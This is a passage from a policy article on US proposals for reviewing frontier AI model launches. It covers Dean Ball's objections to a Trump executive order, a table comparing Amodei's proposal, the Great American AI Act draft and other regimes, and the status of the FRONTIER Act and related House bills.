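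By contrast, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, warned when Trump signed the order that it was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He objected that most lab employees, who have no security clearance, can't know whether a classified threshold covers the model they are training. He also asked what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer.

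Ball was quickly proved right that voluntary review would not stay entirely voluntary, but Commerce used export law against Anthropic and did not need the new order. Part of the answer to his question about the 30 days is that banks and power companies can repair their systems once the agencies learn what a model can do and tell them. Ball doesn't oppose all regulation, and he agreed with Trahan that frontier models need a federal law that overrides state ones.

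The last option is to have no special rules for launches. Hacking and fraud would remain crimes, victims could sue, and developers would decide when to launch. This avoids the cost of a new system, and it was a reasonable position when models could do little damage. The case for it is weaker now, because victims can sue only after an attack has, for example, shut down a hospital, and the hacker may be impossible to find. The government could also still intervene in launches unless Congress limited the export letter as well.

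| Element | Amodei's proposal | Great American AI Act draft | Voluntary review with published rules | No special regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations, plus a revenue test | NSA tests, with outside assessors | None |
| Duty to notify | Mandatory tests; prompt incident reports | Public report by release; incidents within 15 days | No | Only under state law |
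| Review standard | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Criteria for partners, but none for launches | None |
| Power to refuse | Yes, before or after launch | Not among CAISI's duties | No | None new; the export letter remains |
| Penalty | Not set out in the essay | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No | Existing criminal and civil law, after the harm |
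| Appeal | Safeguards promised but not described | The government must sue to collect a penalty | No | Very limited against an export letter |

The draft's audits and Amodei's proposed power to block launches would work better together. Auditors who already know a company's models could warn the government early, and officials could then delay a launch that looked dangerous. The Center for American Progress suggests making such a power temporary and letting both courts and Congress overturn its use. If delays were limited to a few weeks, a company would lose only some revenue to a mistaken one, and defenders would still get a head start when a delay was justified. Congress might reasonably allow longer delays for releases of model weights, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

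Congress has not come close to passing anything like this. In late June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill includes the audits and transparency reports from the earlier draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).
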